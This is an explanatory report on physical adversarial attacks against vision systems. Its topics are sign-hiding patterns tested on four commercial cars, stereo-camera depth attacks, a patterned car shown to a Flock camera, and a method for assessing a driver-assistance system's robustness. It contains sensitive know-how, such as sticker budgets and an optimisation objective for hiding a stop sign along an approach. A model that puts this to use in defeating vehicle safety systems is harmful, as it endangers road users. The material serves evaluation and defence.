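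The team built each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and aimed it at a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. Car C1 displays only stop signs, C3 and C4 display only speed limits, and C2 displays both. This gives five pairs of car and sign, which with three attacks and two surrogates makes 30 combinations.

The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each run began about 50 metres from the sign, too far for the car to detect even a clean one, and continued past it at 5 mph (8 km/h), the speed limit there. The attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when a driver would need it, either before reaching a stop sign or when passing a speed-limit sign. The team made three runs for each combination and three with each clean sign. The cars displayed the clean signs every time.

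Of the 30 combinations, 28 never succeeded and two succeeded in all three runs. The average success rate was therefore 6.67 per cent, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. The two successful combinations were Eykholt's attack built on Faster R-CNN and Zhao's built on YOLOv5, and both hid the stop sign from C2.

The two averages are not directly comparable, because the original papers mostly reported results by frame on research models, while Wang's team counted whole passes by a car. The lower average also depends on the mix of signs, since the attacks hid the stop sign in 2 of 12 combinations and the speed-limit sign in none of 18.

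Published transfer rates did not predict which attack would work. FTE, which had the highest rate (89.8 per cent), failed on every car, while one version of Eykholt's attack, which had the lowest (18.9 per cent), hid the stop sign from C2 every time. An evaluator who tried only FTE would have passed all four cars. The choice of surrogate mattered just as much, since both successful attacks failed on the same car and sign when the team built them on the other surrogate.

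Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They tested only four cars, but counted every vehicle sold by all five candidate brands and assumed that all of a brand's models behave alike. It is therefore safer to treat 33.2 per cent as a maximum.

### What three runs can show

If a combination has a true success rate of p, three runs all succeed with probability p³ and all fail with probability (1 − p)³. A 95 per cent confidence interval excludes any rate that would make the observed result less likely than 2.5 per cent:

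- 3 of 3: p³ ≥ 0.025, so p is between about 29 and 100 per cent.
- 0 of 3: (1 − p)³ ≥ 0.025, so p is between 0 and about 71 per cent.

An attack reported at 100 per cent might therefore work on fewer than a third of drives, and one reported at zero might work on most of them. (The limit of 37 per cent given earlier for Chen's three drives is one-sided, so it puts the whole 5 per cent at one end.)

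Wang and colleagues argue that they cannot calculate statistical significance for a single combination because its results do not vary, but the interval above can be calculated without variation. They also argue that more runs would probably give the same result, because the detector has many chances to find the sign in each pass and the outcome still never changed. This argument is more persuasive, but all those chances share one print, one approach and nearly the same light, so they provide much less evidence than separate drives on different days would.

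All 54 runs with altered speed-limit signs, across 18 combinations, failed. If the runs were independent, the average success rate across the combinations is unlikely to exceed about 7 per cent, although any one combination could have a much higher rate.

More runs would have been hard to arrange because three runs with each of 14 signs already took over two hours per car, and the light would have changed during a longer session. Earlier tests on commercial cars used only one run per attack, as the researchers who ran them confirmed to Wang's team. One success in one run is compatible with any true success rate above 2.5 per cent.

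### Cars that remember signs

While investigating the low success rate, the team found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it has gone. They parked each car, showed it a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, took the sign away and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the spot where the sign had been.

C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there. The new speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the spot where the sign had been. C2 also kept displaying the stop sign until it had passed the spot. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these systems keep a sign's type and position until the car has passed it, however long that takes. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. C1 showed no evidence of it, even after 20 seconds.

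| Car | Sign | Stores the sign? | Combinations that hid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Spatial memorisation is useful in driving because a stop sign still applies after a lorry has blocked the view of it. It also makes hiding attacks harder, because they fail if the system detects the sign even briefly at any point on the approach. Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorisation may be a major reason for the attacks' low success rate.

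That memory cannot be the only reason the attacks failed, because C1 lacks it and resisted all six, while C2 has it and was the only car fooled. The cars' networks probably also differ from the surrogates in ways that stopped most patterns from transferring. Stored maps are an unlikely explanation, because no map would include a sign that stood on a car-park roof for one afternoon.

### Hiding at every moment, appearing at one

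Most papers report the share of frames in which an attack works, averaged over the approach. That average can badly misstate how often the attack succeeds against a car that remembers the signs it has detected. Suppose an attack never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half, for an average of 50 per cent. A hiding attack would always fail, because the car detects the sign in the far half and stores it, while an appearing attack would always succeed, because the car stores the false sign in the near half.

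Wang and colleagues propose two metrics that take this into account. Let d be the distance at which the detector first finds a clean sign, v the car's speed and t the shortest detection that the car will store. The approach then contains m = d/(vt) moments at which the car could store a sign. If the attack's frame-level success rate is fᵢ in each of n equal stretches of road, the system-level rates for hiding and appearing are

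SysHA = Πᵢ fᵢ^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)

SysHA is the probability that a hiding attack works at every moment, and SysAA is the probability that an appearing attack works at least once. If the success rate is p at each of m moments, SysHA is pᵐ and SysAA is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. Over ten moments, a pattern that hides a sign 90 per cent of the time at each moment hides it for the whole approach 0.9¹⁰ = 35 per cent of the time. A pattern that produces a false sign 10 per cent of the time at each moment succeeds on 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 per cent of approaches. Wang and colleagues plot the metrics for two to five moments. With five moments and a rate of 50 per cent, hiding attacks succeed 3 per cent of the time and appearing attacks 97 per cent.

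Multiplying the rates assumes that the moments are independent, but glare or a bad print affects a whole approach, so successes tend to occur together. If they always did, the 90 per cent pattern would hide the sign on 90 per cent of approaches, and the 10 per cent pattern would produce a false sign on 10 per cent. Over ten moments, the true rate should therefore lie between 35 and 90 per cent for hiding a sign, and between 10 and 65 per cent for producing a false one.

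The formula also suggests that the car-park test was unusually hard for the attacker, because a slow car has more time to find the sign. A car that can detect a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to store it has about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph and two at 30 mph. By the formula, a pattern that works 90 per cent of the time at each chance would hide the sign on 24 per cent of approaches at 5 mph and 79 per cent at 30 mph. Motion blur might weaken the pattern at higher speeds, so the net effect is uncertain, but a pattern's failure at 5 mph is weak evidence that it would fail at ordinary speeds.

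The team then applied the hiding metric to printed stop signs measured over 30 metres. The table shows results for the detector each attack was designed for, and averages across six other detectors.

| Attack | Frame average, intended detector | SysHA, intended detector | Frame average, other detectors | SysHA, other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
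| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack fails mainly because of the one stretch of road where it is weak. Eykholt's pattern worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would almost certainly have detected the sign.

The SysHA values are rough because nobody outside the manufacturers knows t. The memory test shows only that one second is enough, so the team averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second. For Eykholt's pattern at 30 mph, the formula gives a SysHA of about 15 per cent if t is one second and 2 per cent if t is half a second.

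The choice of metric can also change which attack looks stronger. Zhao's team had published a hiding attack and an appearing attack. On the detector both were designed for, the hiding attack worked in about three times as many frames as the appearing attack, but at the system level it scored 45.1 per cent and the appearing attack 87.6 per cent. On other detectors, the system-level scores were 12.4 per cent for the hiding attack and 64.2 per cent for the appearing attack. The team had also designed a nested pattern to make appearing attacks work over a wider range of distances. It raised another appearing attack's frame average by about 22 points but its SysAA only from 98.2 to 100 per cent, because the simpler pattern already succeeded at least once on nearly every approach.

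These high rates for appearing attacks were calculated rather than measured. Wang's team ran only hiding attacks on the four cars, and the memory test used genuine signs.

### From missed frames to missed stops

A car that brakes automatically for stop signs can fail to detect a sign in many frames and still stop in time. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with the same lead author, measured how often missed frames led to a missed stop. The team printed full-size stop signs for five pairings of the same three attacks with four detectors. They placed the signs at the roadside, where real ones would stand, and filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 metres down to 4. From the footage, they measured each detector's success rate in nine stretches of the approach.

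A driving simulator then discarded sign detections at those rates. The simulated car also used a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and a speed controller from the driver-assistance system OpenPilot. The team made ten runs for each pairing at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The car stopped before the line in all 150 runs, although the attacks' frame-level success rate averaged about 45 per cent and reached 71.2 per cent for one pairing.

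The attacks mostly failed at the distances that mattered for braking. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 detected the sign carrying Zhao's pattern in 90.4 per cent of frames, so the tracker had registered it before the car had to brake. The tracker needed to remember the sign for only a few seconds, less than the commercial cars do.

The 71.2 per cent for Eykholt's attack on YOLOv2 mostly reflects the detector's own weakness. YOLOv2 could not find even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the same nine stretches, it missed the clean sign 66.4 per cent of the time, so the attack added about 5 points. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

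The simulation may also have made hiding look harder than it is. It discarded detections at random, whereas real misses come in long runs, as they did in Chen's car-park drives. Trackers handle scattered gaps better than long ones.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then designed SysAdv, an attack on the whole system that accounts for how large the sign appears as a car approaches and where the car has to start braking. With SysAdv, the share of runs in which the car overran the line rose by around 70 percentage points. The earlier attacks had evidently failed partly because they weren't designed for the whole system.

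The tests on the four commercial cars did not include SysAdv, because nobody had shown that it transfers to unfamiliar models. Those cars have therefore not been tested against the kind of hiding attack most likely to change what a vehicle does.

### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

A vehicle can recognise an object correctly and still misjudge how far away it is. Some cars, drones and robots measure distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses a fixed distance apart. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted sideways. The distance is

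Z = fB / s

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the lenses and s the shift in pixels. On a surface covered in identical stripes, each stripe looks like its neighbours, and the software may match the wrong pair. With a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, an object 14 metres away has a shift of 6 pixels. A wrong match that gives a shift of 8 pixels would place it at 10.5 metres.

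In September 2026, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues showed in *Illusion of Depth* that an attacker can control this error with simple repeating patterns, without optimising anything against a network. They tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with laser ranging, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and Intel's RealSense D435. With the ZED2, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer.

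They also tested the effect on driving. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle at a controlled test site, which made part of the vehicle seem closer than it was. As with an appearing attack, a brief success was enough, since half a second of this triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. Simulations produced the effect at up to 40 km/h.

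The commercial products in this study were cameras, so the results do not show that a car on sale would brake. Its manufacturer may have it check the distance against radar or wait for several consistent readings. The shifts of 20 and 12 metres are the largest the team could produce, so typical errors may be smaller. The university's announcement includes no response from the makers of either camera.

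Existing defences did not stop the attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose one that uses the similarity scores between possible matches to detect and suppress false depths. It could also help against accidental errors, because ordinary repeating surfaces, such as a striped fence, can cause false depths too. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, said that this makes the error "a safety problem" even without an attacker.

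### The patterned Toyota

Public demonstrations are best read as case reports, because they can show that something happened once but seldom how often it would happen again. The best-known recent example involves Flock Safety, an American company whose roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles and create searchable records of their plates, makes and colours.

In August 2026, security researcher Bill Swearingen took a 2009 Toyota Yaris wrapped in a computer-generated pattern past a Flock camera at the Def Con hacking conference. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quoted him as saying, "We proved it was effective." He also said that he had run about 31 million tests and produced patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried. Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, reported that the patterns could prevent cameras from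 detecting vehicles. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* cautioned that this was a single test and that no video was available yet.

The video, by the motoring channel Donut Media, supports a weaker claim. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes three conditions:

- With no wrap, the camera detected the car with over 90 per cent confidence.
- With the bodywork wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect.
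- With the windows wrapped as well, the camera failed to trigger.

Carscoops does not report the number of passes for any of these. Swearingen said that the camera saves a picture only when it detects a vehicle with at least 75 per cent confidence, but the article does not report any confirmation of this threshold from Flock. Neither Carscoops article includes a response from Flock about the wrap.

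The successful condition also lacks its most important control, a car with its bodywork and windows covered in plain or randomly patterned vinyl. Covering the windows hides one of the features that make a car look like a car, so the covering itself may have mattered more than the optimised pattern, as random paint did in one of Lian's simulated tests.

The 31 million tests do not fill this gap, because they measured patterns against software that Swearingen could run himself, and the four-car study shows how poorly such results can predict what a product will do. According to Fast Company Middle East, his project keeps its most effective patterns offline so that camera operators cannot train their models on them. Independent testers would therefore also struggle to check those patterns.

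The same problem affects the clothing that several companies sell to confuse surveillance cameras. The security expert Bruce Schneier worries that it is mostly for show, and writes in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that "without serious testing, there is no reason to trust the technology".

### Earlier demonstrations and accidental failures

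In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee altered a 35 mph sign with a piece of tape. A 2016 Tesla with a Mobileye camera read the sign as 85 and began to speed up. The researchers did not get the same error from a newer Mobileye camera. Mobileye, which makes cameras and chips for driver assistance, replied that a person could also misread the altered sign. Without a test of how drivers read it, it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to the camera and how much to the tape changing what the sign appeared to say.

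In the same year Ben Nassi and colleagues showed that a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630 could treat pictures of signs and people as real objects when the pictures were projected or flashed briefly on a screen. The pictures were recognisable and contained no optimised pattern. Mobileye did not regard this as a flaw, because its system had been shown a road sign and had recognised it. That is a fair defence of a classifier, but a driver would probably not stop for a sign that flashed up in an advertisement.

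Few researchers had tested optimised patterns on commercial cars before the four-car study. Among earlier sticker and poster attacks on road signs, Wang and colleagues list only two such tests: Jia's test on an unnamed model and a 2024 test of one Tesla's response to false signs.

Pictures and signs can also mislead a car by accident. In 2020 Burger King ran an advertisement using an owner's video of a Tesla mistaking one of the restaurant's roadside signs for a stop sign. Such videos show that the error occurs but not how often, because owners post the failures and not the signs their cars passed correctly.

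OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis by a Californian police department, which found misread plates in 71 per cent of the alerts it received from Flock. This figure can mislead because it covers only alerts, and the error rate across all plates could be much lower. Suppose 10,000 cars pass, one of them is wanted, and the system misreads two or three other plates as matches. About 71 per cent of alerts would then be false, although the system had handled more than 99.9 per cent of the cars correctly.

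### Evidence on real attackers

The interference with Flock cameras reported in the news is much cruder than an optimised pattern. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Flock fear* reports that people have spray-painted, blocked and knocked down cameras around the country. Two sheriff's offices in Georgia reported damaged or destroyed cameras. Drivers who want to avoid the cameras use crowdsourced maps, and some discuss reflective or tinted plate covers, which can break state law.

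Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras* reports that one driver's attempt to obscure a plate drew dozens of comments saying it doesn't work. Even a successful attempt would leave the vehicle's make, colour and body type visible, and Flock advertises that its cameras record those too.

None of these reports describes a crime committed with an adversarial pattern on a road sign or vehicle. This fits Gilmer and colleagues' argument that attackers will usually choose simpler methods. Painting over a camera disables it for everyone and requires no knowledge of its software, whereas a car wrapped in an adversarial pattern is conspicuous to police.

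The lack of reported cases is still weak evidence that nobody has tried. A camera that fails to trigger saves no picture of the car it missed. A driver who misses an altered stop sign may blame their own inattention, and investigators may never examine the sign. Appearing attacks, which make a system detect an object that isn't there, would probably be easier to discover, because a false sign or a sudden stop leaves a record in the vehicle's logs.

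## How to design an assessment for a deployed system

The outside tests of commercial products all had limitations. Wang's team could not inspect the cars' software, and nobody drove a plainly wrapped Toyota past the Flock camera as a control. A manufacturer assessing its own product has the model, can repeat its runs and can choose its controls in advance. The example in this section is a driver-assistance system that detects stop signs with a forward camera and brakes for them. Its speeds, sizes and costs are illustrative.

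### The harm and the attacker

The harm comes first because it determines what counts as a failure. Here it is a car that crosses the line without stopping. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second), with braking at 3 m/s² and half a second for the software to respond, the car needs

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 3) ≈ 39 metres

If the camera first detects a clean stop sign at 80 metres, the system has 41 metres of road, or about three seconds, to register it before normal braking must begin at 39 metres. A hiding attack succeeds if the system has still not registered the sign by then. Many published tests therefore used the wrong distances for this car. Eykholt's stationary photographs, for example, were taken from 1.5 to 12 metres away, where detection would be too late for normal braking. Braking for a sign that isn't there is a separate harm and needs its own test.

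The next decision is whom to defend against. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre treat risk as the likelihood of an attack multiplied by its impact. Their main point is that likelihood depends on how feasible the attack is. An elaborate attack becomes less likely if a simpler method would achieve the same result.

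Records of real attackers support this. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, not by optimisation. In the second half of 2020 the identity service ID.me recorded over 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else. The stop-sign assessment should therefore include a vandal who sticks tape on the sign as well as an attacker who uses a computer to optimise the changes.

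### Budgets in physical units

Nobody standing at a roadside controls pixel values. An evaluator can instead limit what the attacker has to spend, carry or risk.

| | Vandal | Skilled attacker, stickers | Skilled attacker, projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Tape or plain stickers | Printed patches | Projected pattern |
| Area | Up to 600 cm² | Up to 600 cm² | Whole sign |
| Placement | Anywhere on the face | Clear of the lettering | From the roadside |
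| Light | Day, dusk and headlights | Day, dusk and headlights | Up to 200 lux added, after dusk |
| Time on site | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Cost | €10 | €50 | €500 |

These limits also determine which perturbation families to test. Shadows and turned signs belong in the test because anyone can produce them. A tinted film belongs only if the attacker can reach the car, and simulated snow with adjustable flakes should be left out.

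A stop sign 76 centimetres wide has an area of about 4,800 cm², so a 600 cm² patch covers an eighth of it. If the camera's focal length is 2,000 pixels, a square patch of that size is 6 pixels wide at 80 metres and 13 at 39 metres. Digital tests should use those sizes, because a 50-pixel patch would give the attacker far more detail than the camera can record in time for the system to respond.

The evaluator then shows human raters short clips of the altered signs, filmed from the same distances, and asks them to name what they see. Signs that people can no longer read still matter for road safety, but the evaluator should count them separately, as visibility failures.

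### Searching for the worst case

Defences against adversarial examples have often failed against attacks designed for them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists the main failures: ten detection methods, seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference, and thirteen more defences published between 2018 and 2020. In each case the attackers knew how the defence worked, and an adaptive attack on the stop-sign system needs the same knowledge.

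For this system, that means attacking the tracker as well as the detector. Since a hiding attack has to work along the whole approach, a better objective than low average confidence is

minimise over a in A of E over w of [max over t of cₜ(a, w)]

where A is the set of alterations within the physical budget, w is the light, weather and lane position, and cₜ is the detector's confidence at moment t between 80 and 39 metres. The maximum makes the search work on the moment when the sign is easiest to find.

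One search method is not enough. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a checklist by Carlini and colleagues, who recommend adaptive attacks, a varied set of attacks and a check that each search has converged. AutoAttack, a popular package for norm-budget tests, follows this advice by combining two gradient searches, a method that looks for a nearby decision boundary, and the random search called Square. An evaluator of road signs has to assemble a comparable set:

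- gradient search with expectation over transformation, using views from the relevant distances;
- random search that uses only the system's output;
- patterns built on several surrogate detectors;
- a full grid for alterations with few settings, such as the position of a plain sticker.

Adaptive attacks sometimes do worse than fixed ones. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of a language model, researchers ran three attacks against eight defences, each in a fixed and an adaptive version. The adaptive version did worse in 8 of the 24 cases. The researchers suspect that some defences gave the search a noisy signal without making the model safer. The evaluator should therefore run fixed attacks as well as adaptive ones and report the most damaging result from any method.

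When every attack fails, the cause may be an error by the tester. Hamon and Junklewitz tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, a published method for making sticker patterns, and had to repair its code and search for undocumented settings. Their average success rate in digital tests was 75.4 per cent, close to the original 77.5, but it fell to 55.0 per cent with a different set of simulated views. In a further test, a change of perspective cut the rate from 70 to 23 per cent, and combining it with changes of rotation, hue, brightness and saturation cut the rate to as little as 7 per cent. On a real stop sign in their laboratory, a small shift of the camera could determine whether the attack worked. They concluded that such attacks are hard to carry out on real roads without considerable money and skill.

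That is good evidence about GRAPHITE at its default settings, but weaker evidence about an attacker who optimises for the actual road. A positive control helps tell a robust product from a weak attack. The evaluator runs the same search against an unprotected detector, where it should succeed, and then against the product, with the search allowed to alter the whole sign. If the attack still fails with that much freedom, the search probably has a bug.

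### From image files to the whole car

Testing gets more expensive and more realistic at each stage, so the number of patterns has to fall.

| Stage | Patterns | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Image files | 2,000 | Which alterations cause missed detections |
| Reconstructed approach road | 50 | Where along the approach each one works |
| Printed signs, filmed with the product's own camera | 10 | What survives printing and the camera's processing |
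| Whole car on a closed road | 3 | Whether the car stops |

An early stage of testing can discard an attack that would have worked later. When Kurakin's team photographed their printouts, the attack method that was strongest on digital images became the weakest. The evaluator should therefore promote the best pattern from each family and search method, rather than the ten best overall, and add a few chosen at random from the rejects. If the randomly chosen patterns do as well at the next stage as the top-ranked ones, the screening isn't working.

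For *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang calibrated their reconstructed scenes with matching photographs of the real scenes. The stop-sign team needs matching photographs taken from 39 to 80 metres, the range in which its camera has to find the sign.

On the closed road, the testers need to test a clean sign and a matching control with random stickers for every altered sign. They shuffle the order so that fading light does not affect one kind of sign more than the others. They also clear the system's memory or move the sign between runs, since some cars store signs they have already detected.

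### How many runs

If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a success is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ruling out a rate above 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence requires

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

or 59 runs. Ruling out 1 per cent takes 299.

A rule that allows no successful attacks will often fail a good product. If the attack works on 1 per cent of approaches, 59 runs will include at least one success 45 per cent of the time. The evaluator can instead plan 93 runs and allow one success, or 124 runs and allow two, and still rule out the same 5 per cent success rate. The good product would then pass the 93-run test about 76 per cent of the time. The team has to choose before the first run, because adding runs after a bad result invalidates the calculation.

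At the pace of the four-car study, 59 runs would take about three hours, but they would not be independent, because they would share one print, one driver and one afternoon's light. Suppose instead that the team makes five runs a day and outcomes on the same day have a correlation of 0.2. By the formula used earlier for video frames, each day counts as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.2) ≈ 2.8 independent runs, so the team needs 22 days to get the equivalent of 59 independent runs.

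The result also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. Separate limits for day, dusk and night, each wet and dry, would take 59 runs in each of six conditions, or 354 in total. To be 95 per cent confident of all six limits at once, the team would need 94 runs in each condition.

Comparing an attack with its control takes even more runs. Suppose the optimised sticker hides the sign in 12 of 60 runs and the random one in 5 of 60. The difference is about 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12, so the team could not be sure that optimisation had made the sticker more effective, although the product would have a problem either way.

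### Reporting a curve and a map

The limit of 600 cm² is a guess about attackers, and a reader may prefer another. Two products could also both pass at that limit even if one fails suddenly at 650 cm² and the other resists attack until the whole face is covered. The report should therefore plot attack success against the area covered, from a clean sign through 150, 300 and 600 cm² to the whole face, with a second line for the random sticker.

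A second figure maps success over distance and angle, which is the pattern's operational envelope, and gives the number of pictures used for each cell. Saukh tested patches on the YOLO detector and found that the results depended strongly on size, position, rotation, brightness and hue, so the report has to state these too. The system-level result, such as "the car overran the line in 1 of 93 approaches", belongs above both figures with its confidence interval. The report also needs to state how many staff days and model queries the search used, because finding no successful attack in three months is much stronger evidence of robustness than finding none in an afternoon.

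### One score or several

Some researchers would combine all this into a single number. In the 2024 version of *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, Hui Wei and colleagues propose a score called hiPAA for comparing physical attacks:

hiPAA = 0.3 Eff + 0.2 Rob + 0.2 Ste + 0.1 Aes + 0.1 Pra + 0.1 Eco

Effectiveness (Eff) is the proportional fall in the model's accuracy. Robustness (Rob) is the share of six factors, such as distance and lighting, that the method takes into account. Thirty people rated stealthiness, aesthetics and practicability. The last part, economics, is higher for cheaper attacks.

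Wei's team make a reasonable case for a score that combines several measures. Physical experiments are hard to replicate, and some researchers aim for stealth while others aim for a high success rate, so comparing attacks on any one measure is unfair to some of them. The score also gives credit for low cost and ease of use, which a success rate doesn't measure.

But the sum hides important differences between attacks. The "toaster" sticker of Brown and colleagues scores 1.00 for effectiveness and 0.24 for stealthiness, while a sticker on the camera lens scores 0.49 and 0.88. Both attacks total 0.66, although a manufacturer would need quite different defences against them. An attack with no effect and full marks elsewhere would score 0.70 and outrank both. The robustness score is also flawed because it counts how many factors were considered, not how well the attack worked under them.

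Wei and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights will not suit every situation, and that their accuracy figures come from papers with different metrics and set-ups. Even stealthiness is hard to capture with a single measure. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures of image quality, because individual measures can give conflicting results for adversarial images and an optimiser can exploit them.

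Reporting results separately for each attacker is better for a deployed product. hiPAA rates attacks rather than the systems they target, but its ratings for cost and practicability could help an evaluator decide which published attacks to try first.

### Fixed benchmark or red team

There is a similar disagreement about which attacks to use. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, argue that when every team tests its attack on different models and data, nobody can tell how serious the threat is or whether the field is progressing. They put 59 black-box attacks into one code base, ran 14,950 evaluations and published a leaderboard. *BlackboxBench* covers only norm-bounded noise, but Lian and colleagues give a similar reason for using a simulated benchmark. Simulation lets them test every attack on exactly aligned images, which is hard to arrange outdoors.

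The alternative to a fixed list of attacks is red teaming, in which skilled testers try whatever they think will work. Real attackers are not confined to a list, and a developer who knows the list can train on it. The SAC defence, for instance, failed almost completely on a patch design it had not been trained on. Ready-made patterns also understate what a tailored one could do, as they did in Lian's tests on traffic signs.

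The result of red teaming depends on who does it. Hamon and Junklewitz had expertise in both AI and security but still struggled to get one published attack working. If different teams test two products, the results are barely comparable. Red teaming also has no natural stopping point.

The stop-sign manufacturer can run a fixed set of altered signs on every software version to catch updates that make the classifier perform worse. Before each major release, it can also hire a red team for a stated number of days to look for new attacks, then add the successful ones to the fixed set. It should hide part of that set from the people who train the model.

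### What rules and standards require

NIST's taxonomy is the most direct of the official documents. It has a category for physically realisable attacks, whose examples include the stop-sign stickers and Chen's ShapeShifter, and it states that defences need testing against strong adaptive attacks. However, it is voluntary guidance and sets no patch sizes, distances or pass marks.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and names adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. It does not specify what level is appropriate or how to measure it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these requirements, partly because the technical standards that were supposed to fill such gaps are late. They now apply from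 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

On neither date will the high-risk requirements apply directly to the car in the example. The Act leaves vehicles to their own approval rules, and the Commission only has to take the requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A roadside camera that helps manage traffic might use the same network as the car, but it could fall under Annex III and be directly subject to Article 15.

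UN Regulation No. 155, drawn up at the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers vehicle cybersecurity. It requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type and test their protective measures before approval. Its list of threats includes tampering with the information a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. Its companion, Regulation No. 156, covers software updates, any of which could replace the network that passed the test.

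ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It describes how to derive safety requirements for an AI component and gather evidence that the component meets them, but leaves the specific measures and thresholds to the developer.

None of these documents specifies a test with large perturbations, so a manufacturer could assess its car against changes of 4/255, or against stickers seen from 5 metres, and present either as evidence of robustness. An approval authority that wants more relevant evidence has to ask for the sticker's area, the viewing distances and the number of independent runs.
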